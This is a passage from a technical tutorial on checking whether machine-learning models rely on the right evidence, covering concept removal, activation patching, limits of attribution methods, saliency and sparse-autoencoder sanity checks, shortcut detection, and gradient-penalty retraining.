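Finally, removing a concept may create an activation that the model never produces normally. Zero isn't always a neutral value. In the factory example, the danger score was 0.4 even when the Catering Office reported that the pump was running well, so setting it to zero puts it below the score for a harmless message. Tiwari and colleagues checked that every answer was still "True" or "False", and that removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the activation's length on average. Such checks can detect a broken model, but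 they can't show that the model reached a well-formed answer in its normal way.

### When the classifier reads another token

An intervention can also miss because it comes too late. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts from named concepts instead of finding directions first and interpreting them afterwards. For each class, a language model proposes 25 visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, estimates how strongly each concept is present at each place in the picture. The method then keeps those estimates fixed and finds the directions that best rebuild the classifier's activations from them.

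Akash and colleagues test the result by inserting and deleting the concepts in the activations and tracking the classifier's performance. On their scale, a high deletion score means that deleting the concepts greatly reduced performance. The table compares ResNet34, a convolutional network, with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on the same 500 classes.

| Classifier | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
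| ResNet34 | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Deleting the patch concepts hardly changed the transformer's output because its classifier reads the summary token. Akash and colleagues edited the patches at the second-to-last stage and kept the summary token from the original run. That token already held information about the picture, so the deletion score of 0.02 doesn't show that the patches were irrelevant to the decision. The token may also explain much of the high insertion score, since it could supply the right answer whatever the patches contained.

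The concept maps were also poor. The map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the one for "cold blooded" highlighted the rock and water around a crocodile. The map for "yellow peel" did highlight the banana, and the other concepts that were mapped correctly were also mostly colours and textures. An overseer of such a model should remove the concept in earlier layers, before the summary token has collected it, and test the summary token separately.

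Deletion can also fail when the classifier does read the edited positions. On photographs of skin lesions, the method's deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on retinal photographs. The skin concepts mostly covered the lesion's border and the surrounding skin, so deleting them left the evidence inside the lesion intact.

### Copying an activation from a contrasting input

The overseer can also replace an activation with one the model produced on another input, instead of setting a concept to zero. They run the model on a harmless message, save its activation at the full stop, and substitute it for the activation at the full stop of the original message. With this technique, called activation patching, the overseer doesn't have to invent a value for the activation. The resulting combination of activations may still be unnatural, because the rest of the original message describes a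 leak.

Copying activations in both directions helps to distinguish redundancy from interaction. Suppose the model answers "urgent" if it detects danger at either "leaking" or the full stop. Copying a harmless activation to the full stop of a dangerous message changes nothing, because the activation at "leaking" still indicates danger. But copying a dangerous activation to the full stop of a harmless message is enough to change the answer to "urgent". If the model must detect danger at both places, one harmless activation is enough to stop it from answering "urgent", and one dangerous activation isn't enough to make it do so.

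A copied activation carries everything the model stored there, including the sender's identity and the length of the message. A change in the answer therefore shows that the position matters, but not that danger is the reason. To test danger alone, the overseer can copy only the concept score. If *z*ᶜ is the activation from the contrasting input, the new activation is

*z*′ = *z* + ((*z*ᶜ − *z*) · *v*) *v*.

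This more specific test can also mislead, because an intervention can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Jiang attributes this point to a 2024 paper by Makelov and colleagues. In a simple example, an activation has two numbers. The first tracks danger but doesn't affect the answer, and the second determines the answer but is zero on both messages. The activation is (1, 0) for the dangerous message and (−1, 0) for the harmless one. If the concept vector points equally along both numbers, copying the concept score from the harmless message to the dangerous one turns (1, 0) into (0, −1). This changes the second number, and therefore the answer, even though that number was the same for both messages.

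Copying the whole activation would have given (−1, 0) and left the answer unchanged. So an overseer should run both versions, and be suspicious if copying the concept score has an effect that copying the whole activation doesn't.

### Changing the evidence in the input

The strongest test of whether a decision rests on the right evidence is to change that evidence and see whether the answer changes. This is the replacement method from the previous section, applied to the decision instead of the concept score. It measures the evidence's effect through every route in the model, and a well-written replacement is an ordinary input, so the activations are natural. However, it doesn't show which concept carried the effect. To find out, an overseer can change the evidence, then restore the original danger score inside the model. If the original answer returns, the danger concept was enough to carry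 the effect.

*Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025) compares deleting a word with replacing it with a neutral word or an antonym. Its method, ConceptX, changes many combinations of words and measures how much each word moves the response toward or away from a chosen target. Trying combinations helps when words are redundant or interact, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of words.

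To test ConceptX on a known cue, Amara and colleagues wrote 240 instructions that tended to produce stereotyped answers and ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man". ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases, while an older method that deletes individual tokens did so in fewer than 10%. Part of this advantage may come from ranking fewer candidates, because ConceptX considers only words with substantial meaning. It therefore also overlooks words such as "not" and "no". The older method was better at finding the words behind one model's judgements of sentiment, and Amara and colleagues suspect that this model relied on such words.

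Replacing words with antonyms changed the sentiment of a sentence more than deleting them did, but antonyms also add evidence for the opposite answer. A neutral replacement is better for an overseer who wants to know how much the original evidence contributed.

### How well concept explanations reproduce a model

These tests examine one concept at a time. Many tools instead produce a complete explanation, usually a list of concepts and their importance, and an overseer might hope to learn the model's reasons from it. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, CVPR 2026) tested whether such explanations contain enough information to reproduce the model's output.

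They multiply each concept's score *cₖ* by its importance *αₖ* and add up the results to predict the score for a class:

*ŷ* = Σₖ *αₖ* *cₖ*.

They then compare the predictions with the model's actual scores for all classes. One of their measures converts both sets of scores to probabilities and takes half the sum of the absolute differences. A result of 0 means the probabilities match exactly, and 0.2 means a fifth of the predicted probability is on the wrong classes.

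Kumar and Ahuja first checked their measure by replacing parts of a perfect explanation with random values. An earlier measure gave a perfect score even when the importances were random, because it never used them. Another showed much better agreement with the model's top class when the concepts were also random. The new measure gave worse results as the explanation became more random.

The table gives results for seven methods on a ResNet50 object classifier, with five concepts per class. The third column shows how often the explanation predicted the same top class as the model.

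| Method | How it finds concepts | Same top class | Misplaced probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Singular value decomposition | 0.2% | 0.932 |
| ConceptSHAP | Vectors that preserve accuracy | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CRAFT | Repeated factorisation into parts | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ICE | Factorisation into parts | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| MCD | Groups of directions | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| HU-MCD | Groups of directions, with image segmentation | 99.7% | 0.384 |
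| Sparse autoencoder | Features that rebuild the activations | 99.2% | 0.195 |

Even the best method put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. ICE nearly always predicted the right top class but misplaced more than 60% of the probability, so checking only whether the top class matches is a poor test of an explanation. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts, and they soon levelled off.

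These results concern the model's final layer, and some individual concept vectors may still be useful. For example, a danger vector can pass a removal test even if a list of five concepts leaves out much of what the model does. But an overseer shouldn't assume that a concept missing from such a list had no influence on the decision.

### What attribution can't guarantee

Attribution methods promise a shortcut, since they give credit to every part of the input without the overseer having to test each one. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of these methods can't guarantee an answer to the overseer's question. Their theorems apply to methods with two properties:

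- **Completeness:** the credits add up to the difference between the output on this input and the average output on a baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's credit depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The proof also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value, and that part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the overseer is asking about. It further assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

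Suppose the overseer uses the credits to decide whether a model ignores a feature or depends on it. Sensitivity is the chance of catching a model that depends on the feature, and specificity is the chance of clearing a model that ignores it, each for the hardest model in the family. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test guaranteed to flag at least 90% of models that depend on the concept can't also be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of those that don't. Flagging 90% of models at random would give the same guarantees.

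For example, suppose a model takes one number as input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 1. Completeness requires the credit to equal the output at 1 minus the output at 0. If the output climbs from 0 to 5 early on and then stays level, the credit is 5, even though small changes to the input around 1 don't affect the output. If the output instead falls and then rises steeply, returning to its starting value at 1, the credit is 0, even though small changes around 1 change it a lot. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, any credit can occur with any behaviour near the actual input.

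An overseer therefore can't conclude from zero credit that the model ignored a copyright tag, or from a large credit that the output would respond to a small change in the tag. The same problem affects credits for a concept score, because that score is also the output of a neural network.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution might still work well on the networks people train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods based on local changes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they are weaker evidence about whole objects or phrases.

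Direct intervention escapes the theorem because it measures the behaviour in question. Bilodeau and colleagues show that if the output can change by at most *L* times the change in the input, *n* randomly chosen edits are enough for perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

1 − (1 − 2*ε*/(*Lδ*))ⁿ,

where *δ* is the largest edit and *ε* is the smallest effect worth detecting. With *L* = 1, *δ* = 0.05 and *ε* = 0.01, five edits to one feature give a sensitivity of 92%. Ten features together need roughly 20,000 edits to exceed 90%, because the number grows exponentially. Intervention is therefore practical when the overseer has a short list of suspects, and attribution can still help to draw up that list.

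### The verdict on the triage model

The model could have relied on only two parts of the factory message, the sender and the leak. Suppose that the model's log-odds for "urgent" equal the danger score at the full stop minus 1. Log-odds of *u* correspond to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−*u*), so log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5. The first three rows below use the danger scores from the previous section, and the last row shows the result of removing the danger direction at the full stop of the original message.

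| Test | Danger score | Log-odds of "urgent" | Probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| Harmless sender | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Harmless event | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Danger removed at the full stop | 0.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

Removing the danger concept lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.27, so the decision uses the concept. TCAV would also have found this dependence, but its derivative would have been 1 for all three messages and would not have shown where the danger came from.

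Changing the input shows that most of the model's danger signal came from the sender's name. The model is undecided about whether an acid leak reported by a harmless sender is urgent, but it gives a 73% probability of "urgent" to a message from the Safety Office that the pump is running well. It therefore fails the check, even though its decision depended on danger and its concept map highlighted the leak.

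## Sanity checks on the map

A map can have little connection to the model, which is a more basic fault than the one in the triage model's map. An extreme case would be a program that outlines the horse in every photograph, whatever the model computes. To check for this, researchers scramble the model or the detector and see whether the map changes.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced two such tests for image classifiers. The parameter-randomization test works as follows:

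1. Draw the saliency map for a trained model's answer on a picture.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and draw the map again for the same picture.
3. Continue downwards, layer by layer, until nothing the model learned is left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

If a model that has learned nothing produces nearly the same map as the trained model, the map can't help anyone find a fault in the trained model.

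In the label-randomization test, researchers shuffle the labels of the training pictures and train a new copy of the model on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each copy until it got more than 95% of its training pictures right, which it could do only by memorising them. On new pictures, the copies did no better than guessing. They compared each copy's maps with those of a model trained on the true labels. If a map is the same for both models, it can't reflect any real relationship between pictures and labels.

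They measured similarity in several ways. Spearman rank correlation checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. They calculated it with the signs of the credits and again without them, since a pixel can count for or against an answer. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares small windows of the two maps by their average, their contrast and whether they vary together. A fourth measure compared the edges in the maps. These were the results of the parameter test:

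| Method | How it credits a pixel | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | By the slope of the class score | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | By the last convolutional layer, weighted by gradients | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | By the gradient, dropping negative values on the way back | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | By the product of the previous two | Failed |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | By the slope times the pixel's value, or an average of such slopes | Depended on the measure |

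For the methods in the last row, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network had become random, and the similarity stayed high when signs were ignored. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The maps highlighted much the same pixels, but whether a pixel counted for or against the answer had become arbitrary. An overseer whose display shows only the strength of the credit would miss this change in signs.

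Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple routine that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. Its pictures looked strikingly like the maps from guided backpropagation. Such pictures are persuasive because many of the marked edges outline the object that a viewer already believes to be the evidence.

A saliency method can act as an edge detector, for example in a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over the picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter results around it are positive. This pattern, and therefore the gradient, is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random. Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. If a white digit is on a background of zeros, the product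 is zero throughout the background, so the map outlines the digit whatever the gradient is.

### The task and the model affect the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the pictures may have caused some of these failures. In a picture of a single handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight. It is the right evidence for the trained network, but a random network's map may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is perfectly faithful to both networks.

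Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks with more than one candidate object. In one task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. They trained one model to name the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy. In another task, each picture joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps, like those of the plain gradient, clearly differed from those of a random network. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

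The examples cover only two methods, and on a photograph with one central object, guided backpropagation's map still can't be used to tell a trained network from a random one. The test should therefore use inputs that contain at least two things the model could plausibly rely on.

Randomization checks give different results for text and images. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized BERT, an early Google language model, after fine-tuning it to judge the sentiment of film reviews. The integrated gradients maps then had a median similarity to the originals near zero. On images, the method's maps kept much of the picture's structure after randomization, because integrated gradients multiplies the average slope by the difference between the input and the baseline. Leaving out that multiplication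 nearly halved the SSIM between the maps before and after randomization.

The multiplication does less harm in text because each token enters the model as a long list of numbers, and the method sums the credits over that list. Positive and negative credits tend to cancel, and the list has no visible outline for the multiplication to preserve. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend comparing maps with and without the multiplication.

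Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three object detectors, programs that find and label objects in pictures. They randomized each detector's weights and scored by eye how much the maps changed, with higher scores for greater change. The scores depended more on the detector than on the saliency method. EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 with all four methods, and SSD scored 5 with all four. Faster R-CNN scored 1 with two versions of guided backpropagation and 5 with two versions of integrated gradients.

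This is partly because guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at units that set negative values to zero, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. Also, Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that persisted after randomization and raised the SSIM. The parameter test used only 15 pictures and the grading was subjective, but an overseer still shouldn't assume that a method that passed on one model will pass on another.

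### Noise gets the best score

The tests also measure change in a flawed way. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods on the parameter test. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest, those two methods were much better at finding the regions that mattered to the model's answer.

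One cause is that the SSIM rewards noise. For two maps *A* and *B*, it contains the factor

(2*σ*ₐᵦ + *C*) / (*σ*ₐ² + *σ*ᵦ² + *C*),

where *σ*ₐᵦ measures how far the maps vary together, *σ*ₐ² and *σ*ᵦ² measure how much each varies, and *C* is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, *σ*ₐᵦ is zero and the factor is close to zero, which counts as a perfect result. A program that printed fresh static for every picture would therefore pass with the best score. Gradient maps are often noisy, and this helps them.

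The other cause is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomization. Strong activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Binder and colleagues proved that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, the chance that random weights let the weaker group outweigh a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that skip layers. In one such network, ResNet-34, randomizing a single layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

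Binder and colleagues agree that a map should depend on the model. They argue that researchers should treat the test as pass or fail and not use it to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the randomization test. They recommend randomizing the layers from the bottom up, or comparing only the original model with a fully random one. To reduce the advantage of noisy methods, one version of their test averages each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the picture. The gradient methods then looked considerably worse, and the largest gap between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

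Their other version does without a similarity measure. It calculates the entropy *H* of each map's values, which is low when most pixels have one of a few values and high when the values are evenly spread. The score is

(*H*(random model) − *H*(trained model)) / *H*(trained model).

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. A program that prints static produces about the same entropy both times, so it scores about zero and no longer gets the best score. However, the score depends on the assumption that a faithful map becomes more disordered when the model does. None of the ten methods that Hedström and colleagues compared was best on every task.

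A pass therefore shows that the map depends on something the model learned, provided the change isn't just noise. It doesn't show that the map marks the right parts of the input. A failure is a reason to distrust the map on that model and that kind of input. But the picture or the similarity measure may have caused the failure, so the overseer should repeat the test on inputs with several candidates before discarding the method.

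### Features from models that have learned nothing

The same question applies to the concepts themselves, because a sparse autoencoder might produce convincing features even from a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia language models of several sizes, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to judge which marked words had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgments were about equally accurate for the trained and random versions. Accuracy was close to chance only when each occurrence of a word entered the Pythia model as a fresh set of random numbers.

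The features nonetheless differed. Those from the random models usually responded to one or a few words at every depth, while those from the trained models became less specific to particular words in later layers. A random network still preserves information about which word it received, so a feature that fires on "acid" can look like a danger feature even though the model has learned nothing about danger.

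Comparing features across autoencoders may be more informative than scoring the features' descriptions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that features from a trained Pythia model resembled those of other autoencoders for that model more than features from a randomized version did. But a feature without a match may still be real. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), large autoencoders trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B from different random starting points shared only 30% of their features.

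In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. One version fixed the feature directions at random, another let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and a third randomized the part that determines when a feature is active. These autoencoders nearly matched fully trained ones on how well descriptions fitted the features (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features detected known concepts (0.69 against 0.72). They did as well at targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72).

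The version whose directions could move was not fully random. Each direction kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which still allows a component of up to 0.6 along a direction learned from the data. The result still shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence for a feature. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations.

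### Five controls for a concept map

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, notes that randomization tests suit any kind of explanation whose similarity one can measure. For a concept map, an overseer can run these five controls:

| Control | What to do | Expected result for a sound map |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Replace the concept vector with 100 random vectors of the same length | The real vector agrees with the marked evidence better than at least 95 of them |
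| Shuffled concept labels | Mix up which training examples have the concept and fit the vector again | Accuracy on new examples falls to guessing, and agreement with the evidence falls to chance |
| Randomized model | Randomize the weights, collect new activations and fit the vector again | The map gets much worse, above all where meaning depends on context |
| No concept | Use similar inputs that lack the concept | The concept fires no more often than the chosen false positive rate |
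| Concept moved | Put the evidence elsewhere in the input and keep the rest | The highlight moves with it |

Random directions are a good way to check whether background patches score high only because their activations are very long. If an activation has length *L* and contains *d* numbers, its scores along random directions of length 1 average zero and have a standard deviation of *L*/√*d*. With *L* = 50 and *d* = 2,500, the standard deviation is 1. For an activation ten times as long it is 10, so even a meaningless direction will often give that patch an extreme score. If the horse vector and the random vectors highlight the same patches of sky, the map is showing the length of those activations rather than evidence of horses.

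Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so for a fair comparison the overseer should also draw random vectors with the same pattern of variation, as Korznikov and colleagues did for some of their autoencoders. Similarly, if the concept vector was the best of 70,000 autoencoder features, it should be compared with the best of 70,000 random directions, chosen with the same labelled examples.

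With shuffled labels, only the map and accuracy on new examples are informative. Accuracy on the training examples is useless because logistic regression would almost certainly separate two arbitrary groups of 50 pictures. This control takes little compute because it retrains only the detector.

For a randomized model, the overseer must fit a new concept vector. The old vector has no meaning in that model, so its map would change even if the detector were poor. The new vector may still find individual words, as the work on random Pythia models suggests, so the overseer should include pairs such as "is leaking acid" and "is no longer leaking acid", which share their main words. A detector on the trained model should separate the two phrases in each pair much better than one fitted to the random model.

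The factory's danger detector would fail the no-concept control because it fired when the Safety Office reported that the pump was running well. The detector could have learned the sender's name from unbalanced examples, or the model itself could represent danger whenever the Safety Office writes. The overseer can check by refitting the vector on messages in which danger and sender are unrelated. If the new vector still fires on the Safety Office's good news, the fault is probably in the model, and the map showed it accurately.

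Moving the evidence reveals detectors that respond to a fixed place, like the "building" vectors that responded more strongly to the upper corners. In text, the overseer might put the leak before a sentence about the holiday rota instead of after it. The score may change somewhat because the words now have a different context, but the concept should still fire on the leak.

### Inserting a feature's favourite words

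A harder version of the no-concept control takes text that lacks the concept and adds words that usually accompany it. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies this control to features that seem to track reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing activations on worked reasoning and ordinary text. But worked reasoning contains many more phrases like "wait" and "let us consider", so a feature that detects only those phrases would pass the comparison.

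For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words on which each feature was most active and inserted a few into short web passages. They put three words at the start, scattered them through the passage or used them to replace existing words. They also tried short phrases, and words together with their usual context. They measured the effect as the rise in average activation divided by the standard deviation, and counted 0.2 as small and 0.8 as large.

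Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, including those with small effects. In one layer of Gemma-3-12B, tested with mathematical reasoning, 45% responded but only 23% strongly. In one layer of Gemma-3-4B, the figures were 89% and 66%. Each feature's rating came from whichever way of inserting words had the largest effect, and the comparison passages had nothing inserted, so some of the small effects may come from chance or from disrupting the text.

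Ma, Liang and colleagues then examined 248 features that had not responded. They had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each one detected and write counterexamples. These included texts without reasoning that raised the feature above half its usual maximum, and paraphrases of real reasoning that kept it below 5% of that maximum. From these results, they judged that none of the 248 was a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal phrasing of a problem.

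This standard is demanding because a few counterexamples from a determined search can count against a feature that works well on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features. Their theory suggests why such reasoning could be lost in sparse training, which can reduce each part of an activation by a fixed amount and set small parts to zero. Suppose a cue like "wait" has strength 1 along one direction, and the reasoning has overall strength 1 spread over 100 directions, about 0.1 in each. If training removes 0.3 from every part, the cue keeps 0.7 and almost all of the reasoning disappears.

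An overseer can run the same test on the danger detector by inserting "leaking" and "acid" into one copy of the canteen's menu, and the same number of unrelated words into another. If only the first copy sets off the detector, the detector is responding to the words themselves rather than to a described danger. The overseer should also reword the real report, such as to "corrosive liquid is coming out of the pump", and check that the concept still fires.

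### Shortcuts that nobody has thought of

All of these controls start from a concept somebody has named. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can reveal a shortcut cue that the user doesn't suspect, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class.

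They then confirmed that the models relied on the cue. They took pictures that a model had not assigned to the cue's class, added the cue, and counted how many it now assigned to that class. A model counted as cheating if the share exceeded 85%, and as honest if it stayed below 10% for every cue and class. The table gives the SSIM for the tag on hand X-rays, where the task was to estimate bone age. An ideal method would score high in the second column and low in the other two.

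| Method | Cheating model, tag present: map against the tag | Tag absent: cheating model's map against honest model's | Honest model, tag present: map against the tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The maps did highlight the tag when the model relied on it and the picture contained it. But they also highlighted it quite strongly when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is not enough to show that the model relied on it. For pictures without the tag, Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert anyone to the problem. This is clear for guided backpropagation, but the values of 0.35 to 0.39 for the other methods are harder to interpret without knowing how similar the maps would be for two models that both ignore the tag.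 None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

Concept sensitivity, measured with TCAV, gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, TCAV gave similar results for models that relied on these spurious signals and models that didn't.

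They also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog classifier. Among people who weren't warned about possible shortcuts, a model that relied on one got a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the group shown TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

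Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than people can see. They first showed a weakness in the earlier measures. In a simple test, a map of pure noise scored 0.965 for highlighting a known cue, close to an ideal map's score of 1. For each cue, they then trained 100 cheating and 100 honest models on pictures of simple shapes, and a classifier to tell which kind of model an explanation came from. Given saliency maps from models not used in its training, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing.

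The maps held useful information even for pictures without the cue. When such pictures came from the cue's class, the classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time. But it had learned from many models that relied on the same cue, and an overseer who suspects nothing would not have such models. The experiment doesn't show how to find this information for a new cue.

Maps have revealed shortcuts that nobody was looking for, such as copyright tags on pictures of horses and padding around pictures of aeroplanes. Both cues were visible, had a definite location, and appeared in the pictures the researchers examined. An overseer can improve the odds of finding such shortcuts by mapping a large sample of ordinary inputs and investigating every repeated highlight outside the marked evidence. A model's use of background blur is harder to catch this way, because a highlight on the background doesn't show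 whether the model is using the blur or the objects there.

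## Retraining a model that relied on the wrong evidence

The triage model took most of its danger signal from the sender's name. To repair it, an overseer can use the forbidden part of the input again, this time to specify in training what the model must not rely on. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) proposed the method that most later work builds on. The method trains a model to give the right answers and penalises it for being sensitive to anything it should ignore.

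### The loss

The loss that Ross and colleagues minimise adds up three costs:

*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *yₙₖ* log *ŷₙₖ* + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*Aₙᵢ* ∂/∂*xₙᵢ* Σₖ log *ŷₙₖ*)² + *λ*₂ Σⱼ *θⱼ*²

- **Wrong answers.** *ŷₙₖ* is the probability that the model gives to class *k* for example *n*, and *yₙₖ* is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. This is the ordinary prediction loss.
- **Wrong reasons.** *Aₙᵢ* is 1 where a person has marked part *i* of the input as forbidden, and 0 elsewhere. The factor *λ*₁ sets the price of the squared gradient in the forbidden parts.
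- **Large weights.** The *θⱼ* are the model's weights. Keeping them small is a standard way to get a smoother model.

The penalty reduces gradients in forbidden regions but doesn't increase them on the right evidence. A confident model may rightly have a small gradient there, and nobody knows in advance how large it should be.

*λ*₁ is hard to choose because developers usually pick such settings by accuracy on held-out data, which normally contain the same shortcut, so the most accurate setting would be no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the penalty is about as large as the prediction loss. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the model's accuracy to chance.

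The triage model shows what the penalty does. Let *s* be 1 if the Safety Office sent the message and 0 if the Catering Office did, and let *c* be 1 if the pump is leaking acid and 0 if it is running well. The earlier readings then fit

*u* = 1.6*s* + 0.6*c* − 0.6,

where *u* is the log-odds of "urgent". In a simplified version of the method, the overseer penalises the gradient of *u* with respect to the sender. That gradient is 1.6, so it costs 1.6² = 2.56 times *λ*₁. Halving it to 0.8 cuts the cost to 0.64 times *λ*₁, a quarter of what it was. Removing the remaining 0.8 saves much less than the first half did, so a moderate penalty may leave some reliance on the sender.

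Because the penalty for using the sender is too large, the model has to predict the labels from the leak. It might learn *u* = 3*c* − 1.5, which gives an acid leak an 82% probability of being urgent and a healthy pump 18%, regardless of the sender. In a real language model, the penalty sums the squared gradient over all the numbers that represent the sender's name.

The original formula instead penalises the gradient of the summed log-probabilities. With two classes, this equals the gradient of the log-odds times (1 − 2*p*), where *p* is the probability of "urgent". For the original message, *p* is 0.83 and the penalty is about 1.13 times *λ*₁. For an acid leak that the Catering Office reports, *p* is 0.50 and the penalty vanishes, although the model relies on the sender just as much. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues,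 2019) compares the original with GradMask, a variant that penalises the gradient of the difference between the two class scores. That difference is the log-odds, so GradMask is closer to the simplified case.

### The first experiments

Ross and colleagues used small networks with two hidden layers. In one experiment, they added a grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The square's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. Marking the squares as forbidden raised test accuracy to about the 96% that the same network reached on digits without squares.

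They also joined measurements of tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that either set could predict the label. Test accuracy averaged 92%, and fell to 81% when they removed the flower measurements. After training with a penalty for relying on the flower measurements, accuracy was almost identical with and without them.

A third experiment measured how much annotation the method needs. It used tiny coloured images that could be classified by either of two rules. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and three pixels at the top were all different colours, and in the other class neither was true. Without annotations, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as forbidden in about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, made them learn the other rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

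The penalty can only make a model ignore something. Ross and colleagues cite a model of pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had given patients with asthma better care from the start. Penalizing the model for using asthma would remove this dangerous rule but would not teach the model that asthma raises the risk.

### Finding several models without annotation

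If nobody knows which evidence is wrong, the same loss can produce models that reach their answers differently:

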